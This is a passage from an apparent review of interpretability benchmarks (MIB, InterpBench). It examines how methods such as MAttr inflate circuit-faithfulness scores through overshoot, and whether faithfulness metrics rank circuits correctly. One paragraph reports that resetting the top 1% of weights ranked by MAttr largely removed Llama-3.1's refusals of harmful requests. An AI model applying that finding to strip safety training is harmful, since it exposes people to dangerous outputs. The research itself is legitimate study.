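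The entries look slightly better than this in Arad and colleagues' tables. The tables label all the scores as private-test results, but the baseline rows are identical to the public-test figures in the MIB paper. In those tables, edge selection beats integrated gradients on CPR for Mary-and-John in GPT-2 Small and Qwen-2.5. With the private-test baselines, it ties in GPT-2 Small (1.89 each) and is just behind in Qwen-2.5 (1.71 against 1.73). It trails slightly in Gemma-2 and leads in Llama-3.1 with either set of baselines. The ensemble still leads on Mary-and-John with the private-test baselines.

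Many cells in the tables are empty. Of the 11 pairs of model and task (counting addition and subtraction as one task), the ensembles and the path-scoring method cover three each, and edge selection covers nine. Path scoring was among the best entries on GPT-2 Small but close to a random ranking on Qwen-2.5, so without the Qwen cells it would have looked like one of the strongest methods. Arad and colleagues warn that an empty cell may only mean that a team lacked computing power or ran out of time before the deadline.

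Arad and colleagues conclude that no method was a clear winner and that the best one depends on the metric. Mondorf and colleagues say it is unclear whether their ensembles would work on other benchmarks or kinds of model.

The leaderboard stayed open after the competition, and researchers also use MIB outside the leaderboard. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) compared its results with the figures in the MIB paper and reported the best CMD on three Llama-3.1 tasks and the second-best on the other two. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reported first place on the official leaderboard with an average score of 5.6, but *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) found that the method's higher CPR came mostly from overshoot.

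### Non-linear featurizers

A team led by Lea Hirlimann made the gains in the causal-variable track by extending DAS, a method that looks for a variable along straight directions in the model's activations. One extension adds a small neural network during training so that features can mix in more complicated ways. The other, simpler extension only passes the features through a function that compresses large values.

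On city attributes in Llama-3.1, both methods scored 8 to 12 points higher than DAS. For the continent, DAS scored 75%, the simpler method 84% and the one with the extra network 83%. The gains on multiple choice were smaller, at 0 to 4 points. On addition in Llama-3.1, the simpler method was no better than DAS at finding the carried 1, scoring 53% to DAS's 54%. The team submitted nothing for Gemma-2, ARC or Mary-and-John.

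These scores might come from the featurizer instead of the language model. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, an arbitrarily powerful featurizer can match any neural network to any algorithm. A perfect interchange score would then show nothing about how the network works. For example, a powerful enough featurizer could work out the position of the right option from other information in the activations, even if the language model never computes that position, and write its effect back in a form that changes the answer as expected.

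Most researchers avoid the problem by allowing only linear featurizers, assuming that models store information along linear directions. The definition of the test doesn't require featurizers to be linear. Sutter and colleagues argue that without this restriction, researchers have no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept for a higher score.

The proof covers featurizers of unlimited power, and the competition's were small. The extra network was also active only during training, so if the organisers tested an ordinary rotation, the objection would be weaker for that entry. The method with the extra network did about as well as the simpler one, so the extra power did not obviously inflate its score. But none of this shows that the variables belong to the model, and Arad and colleagues ask for more controls before anyone draws that conclusion. One control could be to train the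 same featurizer on a copy of the language model with random weights, which can't do the task. If it still scored well, the score would be coming from the featurizer rather than from the model's ability to do the task.

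## Was the 2026 jump at the top of the circuit leaderboard real progress?

In September 2026, a new method took first place on MIB's circuit leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6 on the private test set, against 1.95 for the runner-up. It led on every model-task pair, by 46% to 343%. Earlier gains were far smaller. In the 2025 competition, the hybrid ensemble's largest gain over integrated gradients was less than 0.6, on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 Small.

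Aryaman Arora and colleagues at Stanford University introduced the method, MAttr, in *Matryoshka attribution*. The private test set makes it unlikely that they won by fitting particular examples. But the leaderboard scores private and public examples with the same formula, CPR, so a flaw in it would raise both scores.

### How MAttr works

MAttr learns one score for each component or connection of a frozen model. All scores start at zero, and each training step goes as follows:

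1. Pick a random circuit size k, anywhere from one connection to all but one.
2. Take a prompt and its counterfactual from the training data.
3. Turn the scores into a mask, a number between 0 and 1 for each connection, so that the numbers add up to k.
4. Run the model on the prompt, blending each connection's own value with its counterfactual value according to the mask.
5. Adjust all the scores a little in the direction that raises the logit difference.

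The mask value for a connection is σ(score + c), where σ is the sigmoid function used in logistic regression and c is the constant that makes the mask values add up to the budget k. If three connections have scores of 2, 0 and −2 and the budget is one connection, c is about −1.11 and the mask values are 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. The top connection carries 71% of its own value and 29% of its counterfactual value. With a budget of two, c is about 1.11 and the mask values are 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every mask value rises with the budget, so smaller circuits nest inside larger ones like Russian dolls, which is where the name comes from.

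After training, the scores give a single ranking, and a circuit of any size consists of the top entries in that ranking. Earlier mask-learning methods train for one circuit size at a time and need an extra penalty to keep the circuit small. Arora and colleagues also trained two of these methods, Node Pruning and DBM, at many sizes and combined the results, which took about 50 times as much compute as MAttr.

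MAttr is closely related to integrated gradients. Arora and colleagues prove that with ordinary gradient descent, its first update is on average a version of integrated gradients that gives the most weight to the midpoint between the two prompts. Later updates differ because the model runs with many connections partly overwritten. MAttr can therefore give a high score to a connection that matters only when another one is missing, which a method that swaps connections one at a time would miss.

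The training target is the same logit difference that MIB uses to compute faithfulness. Arora and colleagues defend this choice by citing Bilodeau and colleagues, who proved that explanation methods with certain attractive properties, including completeness, can do no better than guessing at predicting how a model responds to changes. Bilodeau and colleagues called instead for "a method that directly optimizes the task." This is a good argument for training on a target, but the result then depends on whether the target is the right one.

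### How overshoot raises CPR

The logit difference has no upper limit, so MAttr's training still rewards a circuit for favouring the right answer more strongly than the full model does. MAttr can keep gaining by leaving out whatever pushes the model towards the wrong answer. These gains raise CPR, the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, but count as errors in CMD, the area between that curve and 1.

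Here are two invented methods, scored with the trapezoid rule over four circuit sizes:

| Method | f at 10% | f at 20% | f at 50% | f at 100% | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1.87 | 1.03 |

For method B, the CPR is 0.1 × 1.2 + 0.3 × 2.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.87. B scores worse than A on CMD but much better on CPR, even though its smallest circuit recovers only half as much of the model's behaviour as A's and its larger ones favour the right answer two or three times as strongly as the model does.

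It helps to split the area into two parts. Call the area by which the curve falls below 1 the shortfall, and the area by which it rises above 1 the overshoot. Over the full range of circuit sizes,

CPR = 1 − shortfall + overshoot,

CMD = shortfall + overshoot.

In the example, both methods have a shortfall of 0.03. B also has an overshoot of 1, which adds 1 to both its CPR and its CMD.

These two equations mean that CMD is always at least CPR − 1. MAttr's circuits have an average CPR of 5.6, so their average CMD is at least 4.6. In the tables Arad and colleagues published for the 2025 competition, integrated gradients has an average CMD of about 0.07 and a random ranking about 0.73. The circuits at the top of the CPR board would therefore finish far behind a random ranking on the CMD board.

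A random ranking scores about 0.25 on CPR, and some serious methods do no better. When Arora and colleagues tested rankings of whole components, plain attribution patching scored 0.25 on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2. A perfect match would score 1, which is 0.75 above a random ranking, and MAttr scores 4.6 above a perfect match.

Overshoot is largest for circuits made of connections, probably because they can keep the connections through which a component helps and overwrite the ones through which it hurts. On validation data, MAttr averaged 2.06 when it ranked whole components and 6.59 when it ranked connections. Its highest score was 10.59, on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 Small. At that score, if the full model's logit difference were 3 and the empty circuit's were 0, the average circuit's would be about 32.

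Mueller and colleagues designed CPR to find components that help a model do a task, and MAttr finds combinations that help a great deal. A high CPR could therefore be useful to someone who wants to strengthen a behaviour. But a circuit that favours "Mary" ten times as strongly as the model does is a poor description of how the model arrives at "Mary".

### Evidence for real progress

The lead holds up well when checked for tuning to the benchmark. Edge-level MAttr, the version that ranks connections, also won on private examples, including new names and objects in the Mary-and-John task. Its average there was 5.6, down from 6.59 on validation data, so some of its score may be specific to familiar examples, but the drop is small compared with its lead over the runner-up.

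Weak baselines don't explain the lead either. Arora and colleagues tuned the competing methods instead of copying their scores from the MIB paper. For whole components, integrated gradients averaged 0.82 on validation data with the five steps that MIB used and 1.30 with ten, still well below MAttr's 2.06. On the public test, MAttr beat the ten-step version on all 12 pairs of model and task, by 0.77 on average. The closest competitors were Node Pruning and DBM combined across many sizes, which each trailed MAttr by 0.21. For connections, tuning barely helped integrated gradients, and MAttr's average lead over the best competitor, Edge Pruning, was 3.95.

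Three training runs with different random seeds gave nearly the same average for whole components (2.03, with a standard deviation of 0.04). Individual results varied more, though. On the harder science questions in Llama-3.1, the published run scored 2.99, while the three runs averaged 2.50.

Arora and colleagues also found that a MAttr ranking learned on one task worked well when they used it to build circuits for several related tasks in Llama-3.1, including subtraction, addition and sums about months. The rankings for those three tasks all put the same two attention heads near the top, and earlier researchers had linked these heads to arithmetic. This is evidence against task tuning, although it comes from a selection of similar tasks.

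A further check compares MAttr's scores with components that other researchers had identified by hand. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 Small, MAttr gave a high score to one attention head from the published circuit, though integrated gradients and even exact patching ranked that head among the lowest. On four arithmetic tasks in Llama-3.1, MAttr was at least as good as integrated gradients at finding the neurons that earlier experiments had shown to be important.

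The neuron check also shows that a method can have a high CPR without finding the known neurons. With one optimiser setting at its default value, MAttr found them no more often than a random ranking would. DBM also did no better than random, although its CPR on the addition task was 3.55. Integrated gradients found the neurons that DBM missed, but its CPR on that task was only 0.99.

Perhaps the most convincing evidence comes from outside the benchmark. Arora and colleagues used the same algorithm to find which of the weight changes made during instruction training cause Llama-3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests. Resetting the 1% of weights that MAttr ranked highest to their values before that training raised a score for answering such requests from 2.6 to 84.0, while accuracy on school maths problems fell only from 81.0% to 79.5%. A method closely related to integrated gradients, also limited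 to 1% of the weights, raised the score only to 59.5 and did much more damage to the model's ability to follow instructions. CPR's flaws can't have inflated the result, because the experiment measured the altered model's behaviour. The result supports the learning algorithm, but it doesn't test whether the circuits on the leaderboard match the model.

### What compactness shows

Arora and colleagues themselves point out two flaws in CPR. The logit difference is unbounded, so overshoot at some circuit sizes can hide a shortfall at others. Large circuits also dominate the score, because it measures area on a linear scale.

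They therefore introduced a second measure, compactness. For each circuit size, it takes the share of examples on which the circuit scores the right answer above the counterfactual one. It then averages these shares over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale, so the range from 0.1% to 1% of the model counts as much as the range from 10% to 100%. A circuit that favours the right answer three times as strongly as the model does gets no more credit than one that barely favours it.

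The next table compares MAttr with ten-step integrated gradients. The first two rows are averages over MIB's 12 pairs on validation data. The other two are averages over eight extra grammar and arithmetic tasks for Llama-3.1.

| What the method ranks | CPR, integrated gradients | CPR, MAttr | Compactness, integrated gradients | Compactness, MAttr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole components | 1.30 | 2.06 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
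| Connections | 1.61 | 6.59 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Neurons | 1.47 | 6.22 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| SAE features | 1.20 | 5.83 | 0.57 | 0.47 |

In the last three rows, MAttr's CPR is at least four times that of integrated gradients, but its compactness is lower. It is slightly ahead on compactness only for whole components. Arora and colleagues describe MAttr as better than integrated gradients or close behind on compactness, which is generous for connections and SAE features.

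A variant trained more often on small circuits raises compactness to 0.92 for connections and 0.58 for SAE features, about level with integrated gradients, but its CPR is somewhat worse. The tie on connections is weak evidence that the methods are equally good, because integrated gradients already scores 0.99 or more on several pairs, which leaves little room to improve. On two of the pairs that did have room, both with Gemma-2, the variant scored 0.68 and 0.67, while integrated gradients scored 0.83 and 0.84.

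The clearest experiment keeps the algorithm fixed and changes only the training target. Arora and colleagues ran it on ten tasks, ranking whole components:

| Method and training target | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| MAttr, logit difference | 1.67 | 0.52 |
| MAttr, probability of the right answer | 1.26 | 0.52 |
| MAttr, KL divergence | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| MAttr, CMD | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.17 | 0.50 |

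Training on the logit difference instead of CMD raises CPR by about 0.7 and leaves compactness unchanged. With either of the last two targets, MAttr would have lost to integrated gradients on CPR, so its lead on CPR here comes from the choice of target. Its small lead on compactness holds for every target. This is close to a textbook case of metric tuning, though the paper discloses exactly what MAttr was trained on and publishes the comparison.

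### What a rival method found

The first detailed outside test came in October 2026, from the developers of a competing method called JuntaLearner. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Sankaran Vaidyanathan, Rafal Urbaniak and colleagues address the problem of backups, components that take over when researchers disable others. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 Small, patching the main heads that copy the name had an effect of 0.14, compared with 0.74 for their backups. When the team held other heads downstream at their normal values, the effect was 1.16 for the main heads and 0.60 for the backups.

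JuntaLearner also learns a score for each component. During training, it draws random sets of components and overwrites them, whereas MAttr overwrites everything outside the set. JuntaLearner then raises the scores of the components whose removal hurts the answer most. The sets start large and shrink as training goes on.

On MIB's public test, Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared one untuned run of JuntaLearner with the circuits that Arora and colleagues had released. They found that most of MAttr's lead on CPR was overshoot. Summed over the 12 pairs, 1 − CMD was 9.1 for JuntaLearner and 1.0 for MAttr, which gives average CMDs of 0.24 and 0.92. A perfect CMD is 0, and a random ranking gets about 0.73.

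MAttr's figure is slightly better than its published score allows. Its published CPR for whole components on the same test is 2.06, which implies a CMD of at least 1.06. The released circuits may come from a different run or setting, or the team may have calculated the total differently. The gap between the two methods is far too large for this to change their order.

The comparison covers only rankings of whole components, with one seed per pair. It leaves out the connection-level entry that won the leaderboard, but the arithmetic of CPR and CMD partly fills this gap, because it guarantees that the winning entry's circuits overshoot even more.

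Vaidyanathan and colleagues also have a method to promote, and they introduced their own summary score, the circuit recognition score (CRS). It caps faithfulness at 1 and averages it on a logarithmic scale:

CRS = Σ wⱼ × min(1, f(Cⱼ)) / Σ wⱼ,

where Cⱼ is the circuit at the j-th size and the weight wⱼ is the spacing between neighbouring sizes on the logarithmic scale. For the invented methods above, A gets 0.93 and B gets 0.86. B's overshoot earns nothing, and its weak smallest circuit costs it the lead.

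CRS, a new score, puts MAttr ahead of JuntaLearner on MIB's faithfulness test. MAttr's average curve rises earlier, meaning that its small circuits recover more of the model's behaviour. CRS deserves some suspicion because it comes from the team behind a competing method, but a result in MAttr's favour is more persuasive coming from a rival.

CMD alone would not have shown that advantage, because it uses the same linear scale as CPR. On a grammar task in Qwen3, very small circuits recover the model's behaviour in one curve, while another curve stays at zero until the circuit includes about 1% of the components, then overshoots. The late curve scores better on both CPR (1.01 against 0.94) and CMD (0.05 against 0.06, where lower is better), but the early curve scores better on CRS (0.76 against 0.59).

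The two methods have different strengths when the test changes. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran them on 15 pairs of model and task, using attention heads only, and measured two things besides faithfulness. "Kill" is how much of the behaviour disappears when evaluators overwrite the circuit, and "net" subtracts the average damage that this does to other tasks. Averaged with CRS, the scores were:

| Method | Faithfulness | Kill | Net |
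|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| MAttr | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Exact patching, signed ranking | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

All three methods are about equal on faithfulness, but MAttr scores lower than the other two on kill and net. On its worst pair, its net score is slightly negative, which means that removing its circuit hurt other tasks more than the target task.

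Each method does best on the kind of test it trains for. MAttr trains by overwriting everything outside the circuit, as MIB does, and JuntaLearner trains by overwriting the circuit itself. Arora and colleagues saw the same pattern within their own method. When they trained MAttr by overwriting the circuit, it did worse on CPR and better on a version of CPR that also overwrites the circuit. They call the result unsurprising. A win by either method on its own kind of test therefore doesn't show a general improvement in faithfulness.

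### Which part of the gain is established

MAttr's lead on CPR is real in the narrow sense that it holds on new examples and against tuned competitors, but at most about a fifth of it is likely to reflect better explanations. MAttr leads the runner-up by 3.65. The part of a method's area below the line at 1 can't exceed 1, and a random ranking already gets 0.25 there. If the runner-up does at least as well as a random ranking on that part, MAttr can have gained at most 0.75 from it, so at least 2.9 points, or 79% of the lead, must be overshoot. The true share is probably higher, because a method with a CPR of 1.95 is unlikely to recover the model's behaviour as poorly as a random ranking.

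The remaining gain is modest and limited to circuits made of whole components. On MIB, MAttr's circuits recover the model's behaviour at smaller sizes than JuntaLearner's, and they are slightly more compact than those from well-tuned integrated gradients. MAttr needs only one training run, which takes a small fraction of the compute needed to train earlier mask-learning methods at many sizes. For circuits made of connections, which the headline score is based on, the evidence shows no improvement over integrated gradients except in overshoot.

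The leading results on CMD came from a different method, RelP, a version of attribution patching that treats some of the network's non-linear steps as constants in the backward pass and needs no training. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a January 2026 paper that also had Arora as first author, used RelP and reported the best CMD on three Llama-3.1 tasks and the second-best on the other two. When Arora and colleagues ran RelP on whole components for the MAttr paper, its average CPR was 0.72, compared with 2.06 for MAttr. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the January circuits consist of neurons, but they suggest that a method can be among the best on one of MIB's metrics and mediocre on the other.

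MAttr might do well on CMD if it were trained on CMD. The experiment with different training targets suggests this, since the versions trained on KL divergence and CMD had a CPR close to 1, as circuits that match the model should. But CPR can also be near 1 when a shortfall at some circuit sizes cancels an overshoot at others. A direct test would train the connection-level version on CMD and compare its CMD score with that of integrated gradients. Most of the room for improvement is in Llama-3.1, where integrated gradients still has a CMD of 0.14 on multiple choice and 0.22 on the harder science questions.

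## Does the faithfulness score prefer the better circuit?

MAttr's overshoot came from training on almost the same quantity that the leaderboard reports. But a score might also misrank circuits when nobody trains on it, and this would not show up as a sudden jump on the leaderboard. Checking for it requires two circuits and a way other than the score to tell which is better.

### How the test changes the score

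Evaluators can ablate the parts of the model outside the circuit by overwriting their values with zeros, averages over many prompts, or the values from another prompt (resampling). MIB resamples from counterfactual prompts.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) tests the same hand-made Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 Small with different versions of the faithfulness metric. The circuit's discoverers had reported that it recovers 87% of the full model's logit difference. Overwriting single connections instead of whole components raised the score substantially. Overwriting activations with resampled values instead of averages lowered it, as did overwriting them at every word instead of only at the words the circuit specifies. Some combinations of these choices put the score above 100%, and others put it below 0%, meaning the circuit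 favoured the wrong name.

The score also depends on whether the percentage is calculated from the totals or calculated for each prompt and then averaged. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. In total, the circuit recovers 4 out of 4.5, or 89%. The percentages for the two prompts are 75% and 200%, which average 138%. On the real circuit, averaging the percentages also gave much higher scores, and a few prompts had percentages in the tens of thousands.

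Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. All the Mary-and-John sentences call for a name, so replacing activations with their average over such sentences preserves the information that a name comes next, and the circuit only has to choose between names. Replacing them with zeros removes that information, so the circuit has to supply it too. Two researchers could therefore find different circuits for the same sentences without either being wrong.

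### Models with a known mechanism

Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, so the model's mechanism is known. One Tracr model computes, at each position in a text, the share of characters so far that are x's. Earlier researchers had used it to test three methods of finding circuits, and none recovered the whole circuit. Miller and colleagues traced the failure to one connection, which only carries each character's position to a later component. Positions are the same in every prompt, so resampling leaves this information intact and the connection seems unnecessary. Replacing the values with zeros erases the information, and the model breaks. The answer key included the connection, but all three methods relied on resampling. When Miller and colleagues matched the answer key to the ablation and let every method work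 on connections, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

Tracr's models are also very unlike trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, so a method that does well on them may do badly on an ordinary network. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore used Tracr's programs as blueprints and trained new networks to follow them. Training imposes three requirements:

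1. On ordinary inputs, the network gives the right answer.
2. If the researchers replace a value inside the program with its value on another input, and make the same swap in the matching part of the network, both give the same answer.
3. If they swap the activations of a part that matches nothing in the program, the network's answer stays the same.

The third requirement is new. Without it, a network can answer perfectly and meet the second requirement while parts outside the specified circuit still affect the output. Gupta and colleagues trained their main models until each one met the second and third requirements on every validation example. The collection has 86 models, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified Mary-and-John circuit.

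We can use these models to test whether a method finds the parts that perform the computation. On 16 of them, ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004), a method that learns which parts of a model it can remove. Integrated gradients was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC, and plain attribution patching did badly. An earlier comparison, based mostly on hand-made circuits, had found no significant difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing.

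The answer key may still be partly wrong. When Gupta and colleagues overwrote activations with averages, only the parts inside the specified circuit mattered, but when they used zeros, parts outside it mattered too. They take this either as a sign that the circuits are not entirely correct or as further evidence that zeros are unreliable.

It is also doubtful whether the rankings carry over to ordinary models. Gupta and colleagues found that ACDC's behavior on their models was closer to its behavior on normally trained models than its behavior on Tracr's was. But each of their models is tiny and does a single task. They argue that a method which fails on InterpBench won't work on large language models either, but a method could fail there because of how the models were made. Subnetwork probing and attribution patching both rely on gradients, which the team found were very small in these models,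 possibly because of how strictly it had trained them.

Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, go further and train a network on models whose circuits are known, then use it to predict the circuits of other models. On 16 held-out cases, its median score for ranking the circuit's connections above the rest was 0.946, where 0.5 is guessing. The network may have partly learned what compiled programs look like, which would not help with GPT-2, and Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to models of this kind.

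### Pairs of equal size

Without an answer key, researchers can still check a score against a second measure of behaviour. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this for 14 tasks, ten from InterpBench and four in ordinarily trained language models. The four are Mary-and-John, Greater-Than (completing a range of years with a later year), filling in a Python function's documentation, and predicting acronyms. Each task had a published or known circuit, which Geng and colleagues call the reference.

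They made new circuits by replacing some of the reference circuit's connections with the same number from outside it. The replacements ranged from a single connection to 75% of the circuit, with 30 random versions at each level. Every circuit for a task was the same size, so none had an advantage from keeping more of the model.

Each circuit then got two scores. Faithfulness was the negative KL divergence between the model's predictions and the circuit's on 100 validation prompts. The criterion, Q, was how often the circuit gave the same answer as the intact model on 100 other prompts, with everything outside the circuit resampled. (For Greater-Than, Q counts how often the circuit's year is late enough.) A pair is misranked if

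Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B),

where F is faithfulness, B is the circuit that behaves better by the criterion and W is the other one. For example, B might match the model on 95% of prompts and W on 90%, while the KL divergence is 0.3 for B and 0.2 for W.

When both scores used resampling, faithfulness misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs of edited circuits on the four language-model tasks. The rate rose sharply with other ablations. On Greater-Than, it rose from 4.4% to 53.4%, no better than chance, when Geng and colleagues computed faithfulness with zeros instead. The circuits wrongly ranked higher had a Q about 26 percentage points lower on average.

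Geng and colleagues then compared circuits that existing methods had found, using 30 runs of each method per task. These are the misranking rates on the four language-model tasks, for pairs of circuits from the same method:

| Method | Resampling | Averages | Zeros | Mean loss in Q, resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 1.8 points |
| Integrated gradients | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.1 points |
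| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 0.9 points |
| Subnetwork probing on connections | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 2.0 points |

The resampling column is the most relevant to MIB. Its misranking rates range from 13.2% to 24.4%, but the losses are small, with a median of 0.67 points across the misranked pairs. Each circuit answered 100 prompts three times, with different replacement activations each time, so on most of the tasks 0.67 points is two answers out of 300. Another 100 prompts could easily reverse the order of many of these pairs. Geng and colleagues set no minimum gap for a misranking, and only 36 of the 959 cases involved a loss of five points or more. The two methods with the highest misranking rates also had the smallest losses, which suggests that their circuits were often too similar to rank reliably.

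Changing the formula didn't help much. With resampling, KL divergence misranked 18.0% of the same pairs, the logit difference 16.4%, and a difference in probabilities 17.6%.

The problem is somewhat different for a leaderboard, because it compares methods, and the gaps between methods can be much larger than those between two runs of one method. On one InterpBench model, for example, circuits from attribution patching matched the model's answers 26% of the time, while those from integrated gradients matched 100% of the time. Geng and colleagues didn't test CPR or CMD, which combine many circuit sizes, so we can't infer from their rates how often MIB's rankings are wrong.

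### Do the replaced activations cause the mistakes?

Geng and colleagues blame what they call context distortion, in which the parts inside a circuit still take their input from parts the evaluators have overwritten. In the apple sentence, an attention head in the circuit might normally combine signals about Mary and John from ten earlier components. If seven of them carry signals from a sentence about Gary and Nora instead, the head computes something it would not compute in the intact model. One circuit may score higher than another because this mixture disrupts it less, even if it reproduces the model's behaviour less well.

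To test this, they chose 100 pairs of circuits in which Q differed by at least half a point and faithfulness ranked the circuits wrongly on both sets of prompts. They left both circuits unchanged but restored the intact model's signals on some of the connections outside them. For each pair, they tried up to 50 random choices of what to restore, from about 80% of the eligible places down to about 5%. In 96 pairs, at least one choice made faithfulness rank the better circuit first on both sets of prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% was enough, typically the inputs to a single component.

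This shows that the replaced signals can decide the ranking. It is weaker evidence that they caused the original mistakes, because the search made 50 attempts and the paper includes no matched random controls. If restoring signals changes the order of similar circuits at random, some of the 50 choices would produce the desired order by luck. Checking the second set of prompts doesn't rule this out, since an order reached by luck can still hold on new prompts. A useful control would run the same search on pairs that faithfulness had ranked correctly and count how many it reversed.

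In the cases with resampling, Q and faithfulness are both measured by running the circuits with resampled activations, so distortion alone can't explain why they disagree. The two measures use different prompts. Faithfulness also uses KL divergence, which compares all the predicted probabilities, while Q compares only the chosen answer. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a small change in probabilities can flip a close decision, while a larger change elsewhere may leave the answer the same. A circuit with a lower Q might therefore match the model's probabilities better, so it is debatable whether it is the worse circuit.

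### Can the criterion be trusted?

The criterion Q also comes from an ablation. If replacing activations can distort the faithfulness score, it can distort Q too, so Q might rank the wrong circuit as better.

Geng and colleagues answer that Q applies the same fixed test to every candidate and gives sensible results where the mechanism is known. The ten InterpBench references match their models' answers 97% to 100% of the time, and the published Mary-and-John circuit 99% of the time. Q also generally falls as the edits get larger. On Mary-and-John, it averages 95% after they replace 5% of the circuit, 66% after 20% and 48% after 75%. They acknowledge that a circuit can match the answers without containing the real mechanism, so they claim only that faithfulness ranks circuits wrongly when the circuits are judged by behaviour.

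This defence shows that Q can detect a badly damaged circuit, but not that it can rank two circuits that differ by two answers in 300. Q's sensitivity also varies. On one InterpBench model, circuits still matched 90% of the answers after losing three quarters of the known mechanism. On the Python task, even the published circuit matches only 34%.

The evidence against zeros depends much less on Q. On another InterpBench model, faithfulness computed with zeros misranked 72% of the comparisons between the known circuit and an edited one. The known circuit matches that model's answers 99.9% of the time, and the edited circuits that scored higher match them 61 percentage points less often on average. Those edited circuits are not better by any reasonable criterion. MIB avoids this problem by using counterfactual values. The results with resampling are mainly a reason to distrust small differences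 in faithfulness.

### Missing the model's mistakes

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, September 2026), from the same University of Toronto group, raised a different problem. Jacovi and Goldberg's requirement that explanations cover a model's mistakes applies to circuits too. Zhang, Geng and colleagues compared circuits with their models separately on prompts the model answers correctly and prompts it gets wrong.

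GPT-2 Small picks the wrong name on only 884 of 100,000 Mary-and-John prompts, so these errors hardly affect an average. A circuit that always chose the right name would agree with the model over 99% of the time and explain none of its mistakes. These are the results for four circuits, with averages written in outside them:

| Circuit | Faithfulness | Correct answers reproduced | Errors reproduced | Correct answers reproduced, matched prompts | Errors reproduced, matched prompts |
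|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made, 26 heads | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% | 94.9% | 14.8% |
| ACDC, 402 connections | 1.17 | 97.3% | 11.8% | 91.1% | 11.3% |
| Integrated gradients, 6,498 connections | 0.99 | 99.1% | 41.7% | 81.9% | 42.4% |
| Edge pruning, about 260 connections | 1.49 | 98.3% | 11.4% | 93.0% | 11.1% |

A score that favors higher faithfulness, as CPR does, would rank edge pruning first, even though edge pruning reproduces the fewest errors. A score that favors faithfulness closer to 1, as CMD does, would rank the four circuits in the same order as the share of errors they reproduce. That agreement may be a coincidence, because the circuits differ greatly in size. It also disappears with resampling, where edge pruning's faithfulness is almost exactly 1 but it reproduces only 17.6% of the errors.

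The last two columns control for how undecided the model was. Models tend to make mistakes on close calls, where even a good circuit may give a different answer from the full model. Zhang and colleagues therefore paired each error with a correct answer on which the model was about equally undecided, as measured by the difference between its top two scores. The control narrows some of the gaps between correct answers and errors, and reverses one. For Llama-3.1 on the harder science questions, a circuit with 2% of the connections reproduced 80.0% of all correct answers but only 46.7% of the matched ones, fewer than the 54.9% of errors that it reproduced. For Gemma-2 on the easier science questions, gaps of 15 to 21 points remained at several circuit sizes. On Mary-and-John, every gap remained, though the one for integrated gradients shrank from 57 points to 40.

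A shortage of errors in the training data doesn't fully explain the gaps either. Gemma-2 gets 38% of the harder science questions in the training data wrong, yet a circuit with 1% of its connections reproduced 80.3% of the correct answers on the public test and only 54.4% of the errors. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half the weight in ACDC's search on the Mary-and-John task, the circuit reproduced 37.0% of them instead of 9.3%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

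Adding the right components worked better. Zhang and colleagues searched for attention heads missing from the hand-made circuit and added 63 combinations of a head and a position in the sentence. On 26,000 new prompts, the share of errors the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of the same structure reproduced at most 41.3% of errors. Shifting the circuit's output towards the wrong name, with the same drop in agreement on correct answers, reproduced 20.4%.

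The added heads also showed that the object being given influences which name the model chooses, an effect the published circuit leaves out. Given "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", GPT-2 wrongly answers "Courtney". When the researchers replaced what the added heads read from the object, here "bone", with what they would read from "snack", the larger circuit switched to the right name on 107 of the 137 newly explained errors.

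The improvement would barely change an average over all prompts. The larger circuit matched the model on 137 more errors but 106 fewer correct answers, a net gain of 31 matches in 26,000 prompts. Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting agreement on correct answers and on errors separately, and counting an error as reproduced only if the circuit gives the same wrong answer. MIB's science questions could support such a measure, since the models get between 91 and 271 of them wrong on each public test. The public tests for multiple choice and addition contain only five and seven model errors, too few to rank methods.

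## Can benchmarks tell one sparse autoencoder from another?

Researchers agree on what a model's attention heads are, but a circuit made of SAE features depends on a separately trained network, and another SAE for the same model may supply different features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes Paulo and Belrose's finding that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts learn substantially different features. Anyone who explains a model through features therefore needs a way to tell a good SAE from a bad one.

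### Features, error terms and credit

An SAE rewrites a model's activation vector x as

x = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b + ε.

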